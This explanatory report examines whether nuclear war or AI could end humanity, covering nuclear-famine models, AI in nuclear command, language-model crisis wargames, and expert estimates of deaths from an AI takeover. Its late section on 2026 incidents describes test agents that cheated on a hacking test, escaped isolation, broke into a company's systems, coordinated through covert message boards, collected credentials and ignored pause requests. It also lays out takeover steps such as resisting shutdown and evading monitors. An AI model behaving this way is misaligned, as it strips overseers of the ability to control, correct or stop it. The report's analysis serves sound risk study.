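Xia and colleagues began with an amount of soot, used a climate model to work out the weather, and fed the weather into one model of crops and another of sea fisheries. The crop model covered maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. The team applied the average loss for those four to all other crops, from potatoes to fruit, and estimated how many farm animals the remaining grass and grain could support. Then they removed international trade. A country that had grown only 60 per cent of the wheat it used kept only that 60 per cent, before any loss from the cold. They assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, so for the second year they counted only new production. Finally they divided each country's daily food supply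 by 1,911 kilocalories, on which an underweight person could stay active, and treated everyone beyond that number as having no food at all:

*people without food = population − (kilocalories available per day ÷ 1,911)*

Suppose a country of 10 million people produces 1,000 kilocalories of food per person per day after the war, and a person needs about 2,000 to survive. Under the method, 5 million people get a full ration and 5 million get nothing, so 5 million are counted as starving, although equal shares would slowly starve everyone. Now suppose a neighbour, also of 10 million people, still produces 3,000 kilocalories per person. Without trade, the count stays at 5 million. If the neighbour ships its surplus to the first country, all 20 million people get 2,000 kilocalories and nobody starves.

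Xia's team made the generous assumption that each country would divide its food to keep as many people alive as possible, but a harsh assumption about sharing between countries. For the results below, they also assumed that people would eat half the grain that now goes to livestock.

| Soot (Tg) | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
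| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The team used the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion. The same share of today's population would be more than 6 billion, in line with the later estimate by Robock, Xia and Mian.

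The count for the smallest war, at 5 Tg, is due more to the end of trade than to the cold. Even with 2010's normal harvests and no war, stopping the food trade would have left about 5 per cent of people, or some 350 million, without enough home-grown food. The count for the 5 Tg war is lower only because people would eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. If countries shared food equally, there would be enough for everyone. Even at 47 Tg, equal sharing could keep everyone alive if people ate all the grain now used as feed and wasted no food at home.

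At 150 Tg, sharing food would no longer be enough. The world's food supply would fall by 77 per cent, from 2,855 kilocalories per person per day to about 650 at most. If food could go wherever it would save the most lives, it would feed roughly a third of the population instead of a fifth, or nearly a billion more people. Most of the population would still starve unless people found new ways to produce food.

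Assuming that all trade would stop is pessimistic but not arbitrary. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* points out that governments restricted rice exports during the much milder crisis of 2007–2008. In a trade model that Jehn and colleagues published in 2025, most countries lose between half and all of their food imports after a war that produces 37 Tg of soot, mainly because the big exporters are in the regions that cool most.

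### What the famine estimates leave out

Xia's team modelled the effects of cold and darkness on farms that otherwise worked normally, but after a real war many farms would not, because farmers would run short of diesel, fertiliser, pesticides and spare parts. Jehn cites research suggesting that losing such supplies could cut production by up to 70 per cent, partly on top of the losses from cold. A single bomb exploded 350 kilometres up could send an electromagnetic pulse, an intense burst of radio waves, across almost the whole of Europe or the United States, and WHO thought it highly probable that such a pulse would disable electronics controlling power and water. Frost reaching deeper into the soil could also burst water mains across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The crop model also left out killing frosts, the loss of pollinating insects, ultraviolet damage, fighting over food, and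 epidemics among people weakened by hunger.

Other omissions make the famine look worse than it might be. The team did not subtract the people killed by the explosions, who would no longer need food. They assumed farmers would keep planting the same crops in the same places, although some could switch to potatoes or other cold-tolerant plants. Governments might ration stored grain to make it last beyond the first year. The team also left out seaweed and other resilient foods, and some researchers think that these, combined with continued trade, could prevent most of the famine.

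No one can calculate how far the two sets of omissions offset each other. Xia's team also relied on a single climate model and a single crop model, and simulated each of the larger wars only once. Their 5.3 billion is best read as a rough estimate of how many people would have nothing to eat if cities produced 150 Tg of soot, trade stopped and people changed little about how they farmed.

### Whether nuclear war could kill everyone

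Even under those assumptions, about 1.4 billion people in the 2010 population would still have food. Humans would go extinct only if all of them died, along with everyone who lives by fishing, herding or hunting in places that no model covers.

People would survive in more than one region. None of the nine nuclear-armed states lies in the Southern Hemisphere, which would cool less because it has more ocean. Australia did far better than most countries in Xia's simulations, even with 150 Tg of soot, because it lives largely on its own wheat, whose yields fell little or even rose. That result depends heavily on how one model simulates wheat. New Zealand might cool by up to 5 °C and lose between 8 and 61 per cent of its crop yields, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how the country could feed itself. Grain might not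 ripen in its far south. A 61 per cent loss would be a disaster for farmers, but it would not necessarily cause famine, because New Zealand normally exports much of what it grows.

Very little land would be enough to keep some people alive. Wheat in the tropical growth chamber produced 2.1 tonnes per hectare. At that yield, one hectare provides enough calories for about ten people, ignoring seed and spoilage, so a million people would need about 1,000 square kilometres. Everyone would starve only if farming failed almost everywhere at once, including in the tropics, and did not resume until the climate recovered. Fish would also provide some food, because the growth of plankton, on which they ultimately feed, falls by 37 per cent at 150 Tg, compared with about 90 per cent for crop production.

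Fallout is also unlikely to give everyone a lethal dose of radiation. Ground bursts produce the most fallout, but they contaminate mainly the land downwind. The particles that large bombs lift into the stratosphere lose much of their radioactivity before they come down.

Those who take extinction more seriously argue that calories are the wrong measure, because people also need a working society to grow and distribute food. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the congressional study that collected the old casualty estimates, OTA said survivors would have to restore production before their stocks ran out. They could live at first on what was left in warehouses, but machines would wear out faster than factories could replace them, and conditions would get worse before they got better. OTA expected a surviving nation to be much weaker than its remaining people and equipment would suggest.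 It said nobody knew how to estimate the chance that industrial civilisation would collapse in the areas attacked.

This is a good argument for expecting many more deaths than the famine models show, but it is far from showing that humans would go extinct. If the loss of fertiliser, fuel and machinery cut the food remaining in Xia's worst case by 70 per cent, there would still be enough for about 400 million people. Collapse would also be hardest on those who depend most on industry. A family that farms by hand and keeps its own seed already lives without much of what people in cities would lose.

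A stronger argument is that disasters could arrive together. If ten isolated groups each had an even chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand. But their fates might not be independent, because every group would face the same cold and increase in ultraviolet light, and a new epidemic, a second war or a hostile AI system could strike people already weakened by hunger. Most climate simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, so slower changes could also have gone undetected. Jehn cites one study that found a nuclear war would probably cause a mass extinction of other species.

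Some of these dangers would still have trouble reaching everyone. Travellers spread epidemics, and few ships or aircraft would be running after a collapse. A hostile AI system might be able to search for survivors, but the AI, rather than the war, would then be killing them. On present evidence, a nuclear war by itself is very unlikely to end the human species, though it could kill most people and leave the rest far less able to survive later disasters.

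## How AI could make nuclear war more likely

AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon, because it can affect the sensors, analysts, advisers and communication links that a leader depends on when ordering a launch. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, gathered more than 60 specialists to discuss the subject. The FAS account of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), records no agreement on whether AI will make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall, but the participants did agree that the risk varies greatly with what AI is used for.

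### From a sensor to a launch order

The United States uses infrared and radar sensors to detect missiles. Computers already do much of the processing, and officers judge whether an attack is under way. AI could produce an assessment sooner by combining the sensor data with records of past launches and intelligence about an enemy's forces.

Advisers then brief the president, who can consult the Black Book, a binder of reference material for a rapid nuclear decision. In a background paper for the meeting, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, describes how a series of small changes could turn the binder into an AI adviser. Staff might put it on a tablet, link it to databases, add software that predicts what the president wants to know, and finally let the software recommend a course of action.

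Once the president decides to use nuclear weapons, officers send the order to submarines, bombers and missile crews by landline and radio. If an attack had cut some of these links, AI could find a route that still worked. Long considers this use fairly low-risk. Letting AI reassign missiles to new targets during a war would be much riskier.

A government could also take the launch decision away from people. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once activated, would enable a launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions were met. Long suggests that a ruler who trusted neither the generals nor any successor might want an AI version.

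### False warnings, misplaced trust and lost time

In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the case to explain why AI could make such errors harder to catch. Officers often cannot see how an AI system reached its conclusion, so they have little to check. An enemy could also feed false signals to the sensors or corrupt the system's training data.

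Engineers have plenty of data on missile tests and space launches, but none on a large nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. They therefore have to use simulations to test whether a warning system can recognise an attack, which is its most important task.

Long argues that the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from the existing, partly automated system. Long gives no error rates, and secrecy would make them hard for outsiders to check. Still, the existing system is the right comparison, and the 1983 false alarm happened without modern AI.

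People are less likely to judge correctly, as Petrov did, if they defer to the machine. Psychologists call this deference automation bias, and FAS expects it to be strongest when people are short of time and overloaded with information. Operators who rely on a system for years may also lose the skill to do its work. Others make the opposite mistake and ignore a good system after it has been wrong once. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that, as a minimum safeguard, leaders must know which assessments came from AI, be able to question them, and have the authority and time to disregard them.

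A missile takes only about half an hour to fly between continents, so leaders already have little time to decide. Faster analysis could give them more. If AI confirmed in one minute what used to take officers five, the president would gain four minutes to think. But FAS fears that governments would use those minutes to act sooner, consulting fewer people and cross-checking less. If each side expects the other to move fast, each has a reason to move faster still. One panellist at the February meeting pointed out that delay can calm a crisis by giving diplomats a chance to talk.

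### Reasons to strike first

Nuclear deterrence depends on enough of a country's weapons surviving a surprise attack for it to retaliate, which is called a second strike. Countries therefore hide some of their missiles in submarines or move them around on lorries. AI could help an attacker find these missiles by searching huge amounts of sensor data.

Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20, and on average two survive to fire back. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to 82 per cent. A first strike would therefore still be extremely dangerous for an attacker with good tracking, but might not be if the tracking were nearly perfect.

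The country with the launchers would not know how well its rival could track them. In a crisis, it might fire early because it feared losing them, even if it was wrong. FAS raises this "use or lose" problem only briefly and offers no evidence that any country can track hidden forces well enough to threaten them. Countries with small arsenals would have the most reason to worry.

AI also makes cyberattacks easier by finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. A government that discovered intruders in its nuclear command network could not easily tell whether they had come to spy or to block a launch order. Conventional warfare creates a similar danger because some radars and command posts serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces. An attack meant to disable a country's air-defence radars could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

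Finally, states could fight over AI itself. FAS warns that if leaders believed a rival was about to gain a permanent military lead through AI, they might try to disrupt the rival's AI infrastructure first. Data centres have already become potential targets in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and an attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could escalate. This danger could arise before anyone had built a system that gave such a lead, because leaders would act on what they expected AI to do.

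If leaders thought instead that progress would be gradual and easy to copy, they would have much less reason to attack. One hopeful precedent is that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Several researchers have tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handle nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each model predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

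In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side escalated at least as far as threatening strategic strikes. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side used tactical nuclear weapons or went further, its opponent de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time.

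GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. The scenarios with time limits also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines. Even so, a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to a rule Payne added to simulate accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. In two of the three all-out wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which an accident escalated to all-out war. Payne reports this too, but some press coverage did not make it clear.

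The critique also notes that nuclear strikes made up at most 11 per cent of any model's actions. This fits with the 95 per cent figure because the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent one-in-ten chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. The 95 per cent figure is therefore high largely because the games were long, though a single such choice would also be enough to make a real war nuclear.

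In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) accept that the games reveal something about language models but deny that they show how human leaders would behave. They suspect the models escalate because of their training data. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

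A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

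Differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and could win or lose, while the models in the benchmark gave a single recommendation and faced no opponent. Jensen and colleagues also asked the same escalation question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. On 24 per cent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others, so a president who asked twice could get opposite advice.

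Neither study tested human experts on the same scenarios, so neither can show whether people would have done better. In an earlier simulation of a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. This work doesn't establish a probability of war, but it does give governments good reason not to rely on such models for advice in a nuclear crisis, particularly as results for one version may not hold for the next.

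### How AI could lower the risk

AI could also prevent mistakes. Better analysis of sensor data might expose a false alarm before it reached a president. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and Long thinks AI could make such targeting errors less likely. AI could also predict when equipment will fail, find weaknesses in command networks before an enemy does, and help check whether countries are keeping to arms-control agreements.

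Verification may be the most valuable of these uses now that New START has lapsed. Governments are more likely to accept limits if they can detect cheating. But the software that counts a rival's mobile launchers for a treaty could also help target them. FAS recommends starting with tasks where a failure would do little harm, such as maintenance, and requiring a new review before a tool moves into a more sensitive role.

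### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording. In May 2026 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing the president's decision and for carrying it out. Britain promises "human political control" of its weapons, and Russia says human judgement plays "a decisive role". India made its statement in February 2026. China and the United States jointly affirmed the principle of human control in November 2024.

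After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work.

If governments kept these promises, no machine would launch missiles by itself. The promises do much less to prevent a president from ordering a launch after a false warning or bad advice from an AI system. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations. However, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that countries may find it easier to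 agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions.

### What this means for preparation

A nuclear war that AI helped start would do the same physical damage as any other war with the same weapons and targets, so the same shelters and food stocks would help, unless an AI system was still trying to kill the survivors. But people might get less warning. Weeks of rising tension would give families time to leave the cities and governments time to move food, but a false alarm could start a war within an hour, leaving people with only the shelters and stocks already in place. If cyberattacks had also cut electricity and communications, local officials would need printed plans and the authority to open food stores without orders from the capital.

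## Whether AI could kill everyone

People who fear that AI could kill everyone are mostly worried about a misaligned system that becomes more powerful than humanity, not about nuclear war. Such a system might try to kill people or act without regard for whether they live.

### From misaligned AI to mass death

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise contains several separate claims, so the argument is easier to examine in five steps:

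1. People build AI systems far more capable than themselves, or so many systems of human ability that together they outmatch humanity.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Those goals give the systems reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.
4. People fail to detect or stop them, and they take over.
5. Once in power, they kill everyone, either deliberately or as a side effect of something else.

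None of these steps requires an AI system to be conscious or to hate anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that a catastrophe would not require any explicit intention to harm people.

Sceptics dispute every step of the argument. Some doubt that enlarging today's language models will produce the necessary planning ability, and think developers would first have to invent a different design. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles might matter for decades, but that their question covers the next few thousand years. Governments could also ban the research, but any developer that carried on would gain an advantage over those that stopped.

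The dispute about goals is harder to settle. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, found 12 speakers who argued that misaligned goals would lead to catastrophe, partly on the grounds that most possible goals leave no place for humans. But developers train a system on human writing and correct its behaviour rather than picking its goals at random, so the proportion of possible goals that would suit people is a poor guide to the goals a trained system will have.

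The third step is more plausible. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers and electricity, and a system cannot reach its goal after people switch it off. But a system with a modest goal might need few resources and have little reason to fight for more.

People might also catch a dangerous system before it took over, but Cappelen and colleagues argue that safeguards have to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful. Monitors that caught 99.9 per cent of takeover attempts, for example, would still miss one in every thousand, and a single missed attempt might be enough for AI to take over.

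Humanity survives if any one of four barriers holds: a scientific obstacle, a ban, AI systems with harmless goals, or reliable detection. If each barrier had an even chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, all four would fail about 6 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but they show that someone can doubt every barrier and still expect humanity to survive. To dismiss the danger, though, a person must be very confident in at least one barrier or fairly confident in several. In a 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

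### Losing power, losing many lives and losing everyone

An AI takeover could leave people alive but without power, kill a large share of them, or kill everyone.

Cappelen and colleagues also distinguish between degrees of lost power. They count humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political control but still leave people free to run their own lives, though not if the systems dominate so completely that nobody can make a meaningful choice.

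An AI system in power might keep people alive because it needed them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast difference in power are not enough to guarantee catastrophe, and considers cases in which AI systems compete for what humans produce. Such systems would have a reason to keep people alive, just as a ruler who lives off farmers has a reason not to starve them. The paper's bleakest case is a powerful system with no long-term stake in humanity. Once robots could do all the work that people do, AI systems would no longer have an economic reason to keep anyone alive.

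### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, of the American think tank RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether an AI system could kill every human if it tried, and left aside whether it would try. As Michael Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining whether AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases.

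They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. Research on nuclear famine also projects survivors in its worst cases.

The team could not determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 alive. Their position would be desperate, since a city of a million would have about a hundred people left, but Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.9999 per cent of people to leave only 8,200. Vermeer believes that an engineered attack could come close to killing everyone it reached.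 The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood the danger, because an AI system would have to find and kill those people separately.

Greenhouse gases worried the team more than they had expected. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, whereas ordinary climate change would leave habitable places, if only near the poles. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report, the team called this a "true extinction threat" that might disprove their hypothesis. But they were unsure what AI would contribute, and whoever made the gases would have to hide an enormous industrial project from international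 monitoring.

The RAND team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed by any of these means:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

An AI system that lacked any one of these four capabilities would fail to kill everyone. The need to run without people is a severe constraint, because power stations and data centres depend on workers. A system that killed those workers too early would soon lose its electricity, while some people were still alive. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

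### If the AI had already taken over

Critics object that the RAND study considered attacks on people who were still free to respond. An AI system might take control first and then spend as long as it liked deciding what to do with humanity. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The critics cite the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people, or about 0.01 per cent.

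This is a serious gap in the study. RAND expects survivors after an epidemic mainly because some communities would isolate themselves, but a system that already ruled the world could stop them. It would also have less need to hide its plans, and it could keep people working in power stations until it had built robots to replace them, which would remove the most severe constraint on RAND's list.

Yet the critics' argument requires an AI system to take over the whole world and stay in power, which would also be difficult. RAND did not study whether an AI system could do this. The Dutch example shows that a small country can fall quickly to a stronger neighbour, but the occupation lasted only five years because other countries went on fighting. A takeover could be permanent only if no such countries were left and no rival AI system was strong enough to resist.

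The critics also object that RAND considered only three methods, when a system much smarter than its opponents might find others. They are right that the study can't rule out extinction. But nobody can assess methods that haven't been thought of, and the possibility that they exist doesn't show that extinction is likely.

RAND also concluded that, in the three cases it studied, extinction was implausible unless someone intended it. That may not hold after an AI takeover. People have unintentionally driven many animal species to extinction by using the land those species lived on, and an AI system could do the same to people.

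### How many people a takeover would kill

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI system that cared nothing for people would still have uses for the energy in plants, animals and sunlight, and that people would die when it took that energy. It might also kill people to prevent them from building a second superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) that could compete with it. In a conversation on Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

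Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, reach a starker conclusion in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). They expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs beat the best players. Adler, in a review with the same title, stresses that they are describing what would happen if someone built such a system with methods like today's. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is possible to give a superintelligence the right goals, but developers might have only one chance to do so.

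Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a powerful system would gain almost nothing by killing people. Christiano guessed that killing them would increase the resources the system could eventually use, including those beyond Earth, by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about 100 dollars a year, and people already spend far more than that protecting nature. A system that cared about humans even slightly might therefore spare them. Soares answered that making an AI system care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. The system might also care about something only roughly like humans, and replace people with a version it preferred.

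In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all living people would die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction within 300 years. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI system altered them so drastically, without their consent, that little of the original person remained.

Greenblatt gives three reasons why people might die:

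- **Conflict.** A system might kill people to win power or keep it, and failed attempts by other systems could kill many more.
- **Industry.** Factories and power plants could spread until they boiled the oceans or destroyed the living world.
- **Desire.** A system might actively want people dead, or want to change them beyond recognition.

Industry is the largest source of extinction risk in the estimate. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI system's expansion by less than a month, so a very weak motive might be enough to make it do so. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a weak motive at 85 per cent. The system might care about people a little for their own sake, or it might expect some other power, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them. But Greenblatt sees about a 20 per cent chance that a weak motive would not be enough, for instance because rival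 systems were racing to expand and none could afford a delay. The chance that a weak motive both exists and suffices is therefore:

*0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70 per cent*

Greenblatt estimates a 15 per cent chance that industry would kill everyone, after allowing for stronger motives and for systems that do not want to expand quickly. A desire to kill adds 4 percentage points and conflict adds 5, for a total of about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die on average, so the expected death toll is roughly half of humanity.

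Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative, and the result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance they give that an AI would care at least slightly about people. One reader who accepted the reasoning put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the chance that a weak motive exists and suffices falls from 68 to 12 per cent, and industry becomes likely to kill most people. Nobody has evidence to decide between the two figures, because nobody has built this kind of system.

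The researcher John Clark Levin thinks Greenblatt's middling outcomes are unlikely, and expects that either very few people would die or almost everyone would. Levin argues that people would fight an AI system that was boiling the oceans, and either they would win early or the system would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin also argues that societies tend to hold up under attack until their defences fail, after which deaths rise sharply, as happens when an epidemic overwhelms hospitals. Counting futures with no takeover, Levin estimates a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny, powerless remnant, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. If a takeover did happen, Levin would expect about 89 per cent of people to die.

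Levin compares the situation to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak because passengers are all in the same crash, while humanity is spread across the planet. An AI system might start a nuclear war to weaken its opponents, but such a war could kill billions of people and still leave billions alive. The argument about failing defences is better, since people who had lost their hospitals, armies and electricity would have little protection against a second attack.

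Conflict seems a more convincing reason than indifference to expect mass death. A system that cared slightly about people might spare them when it faced no threat, but could still kill them if they threatened its survival or a rival was about to defeat it. Christiano thinks war between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because even a few days' delay could be decisive in a war.

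### Disasters that need no hostile AI

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans and sorts possible cases by who, if anyone, intends it. Its five categories are omnicide that no one intends and omnicide intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI system. Only the last category requires an AI system that intends to kill.

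In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended omnicide, robots gradually take over the economy, gain legal rights and outnumber human voters. Solar panels and machinery become more profitable than crops, so they spread over farmland until most people starve. Food stores would only postpone those deaths, because the land would not return to farming when the stores ran out. The deaths in the story are not all unintended, since the machines also kill people who rebel. It is also unclear why billions of people would let their governments reach that point, although Critch and Tsimerman suggest that people might welcome each early step because it made life easier.

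In their story about states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line. One violation triggers another until the drones are fighting a world war that leaders can't stop. Automated decisions could speed up a nuclear crisis in a similar way. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine to bargain with. In another story, terrorists use AI simulations to rehearse an attack on all of humanity.

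These stories show that making AI obedient would not remove the danger, because an obedient system could help people kill one another. They don't indicate how likely any of these disasters is, and Critch and Tsimerman present them only as possibilities to avoid. Their threshold is also lower than RAND's. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would count as omnicide if 99 per cent is "almost all", but it would leave more than 80 million survivors. Victory, exhaustion or death would also give most human attackers a reason to stop, whereas an AI system in permanent control might never have to.

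### AI agents outside human control in 2026

Until recently, the debate about loss of control relied mostly on theory and laboratory tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says the agents took dangerous actions that no human had directed.

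The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and began sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. About 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they believed the test would also check how they had obtained it. The test did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

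This supports two steps of the takeover argument on a small scale. The agents pursued an aim that their makers had not intended, and some left their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. They were also hard to stop. In early July, engineers repaired a server and unknowingly erased the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that staff failed to notice for weeks. The first message dated from 12 May, and the security alert that exposed the wider activity came on 19 July. One team had seen some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled the July repair did not understand its significance.

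But the agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause, so they were far from united. OpenAI found that they were trying to pass a test, and its account contains no sign that they were trying to hurt anyone. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models had been told to attack a simulated target and that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal of its own or deliberately trying to escape. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a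 failure of alignment, a judgement that suits the company. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer.

In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation had also found agents built on the two companies' models taking unauthorised actions online. Together, these cases show that agents can evade some technical controls and go unnoticed for a time, which is part of one capability on RAND's list. None shows an AI system seeking human extinction, controlling the machinery needed to cause it, or surviving without people to maintain its computers.

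OpenAI was able to end its incident because the agents were running on computers it controlled. It expects other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. If thousands of people had already copied a model, no company could cut off access to it.

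## When a refuge would make the difference between recovery and extinction

A refuge can determine whether humanity survives only if a disaster kills nearly everyone outside it and spares the people inside. A nuclear war would probably leave too many survivors elsewhere for a refuge to matter, and a hostile AI system might kill the people in the refuge too. Supporters think enough disasters could fall between these extremes to justify building refuges.

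### The case for building refuges

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) quotes a 2007 argument by Jason Matheny. Governments had built elaborate bunkers for their leaders and planned remote vaults for seeds, but Matheny knew of no self-sufficient, permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity. He wrote that fewer than 100 founders first populated the Americas and Polynesia. He added that 100 people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but called this "a small setback compared to extinction".

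Matheny drew on the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the draft of a 2008 book chapter, starts from the sizes of past disasters. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event with more than *s* deaths roughly follows a power law:

*P(deaths > s) = k × s^(−α)*

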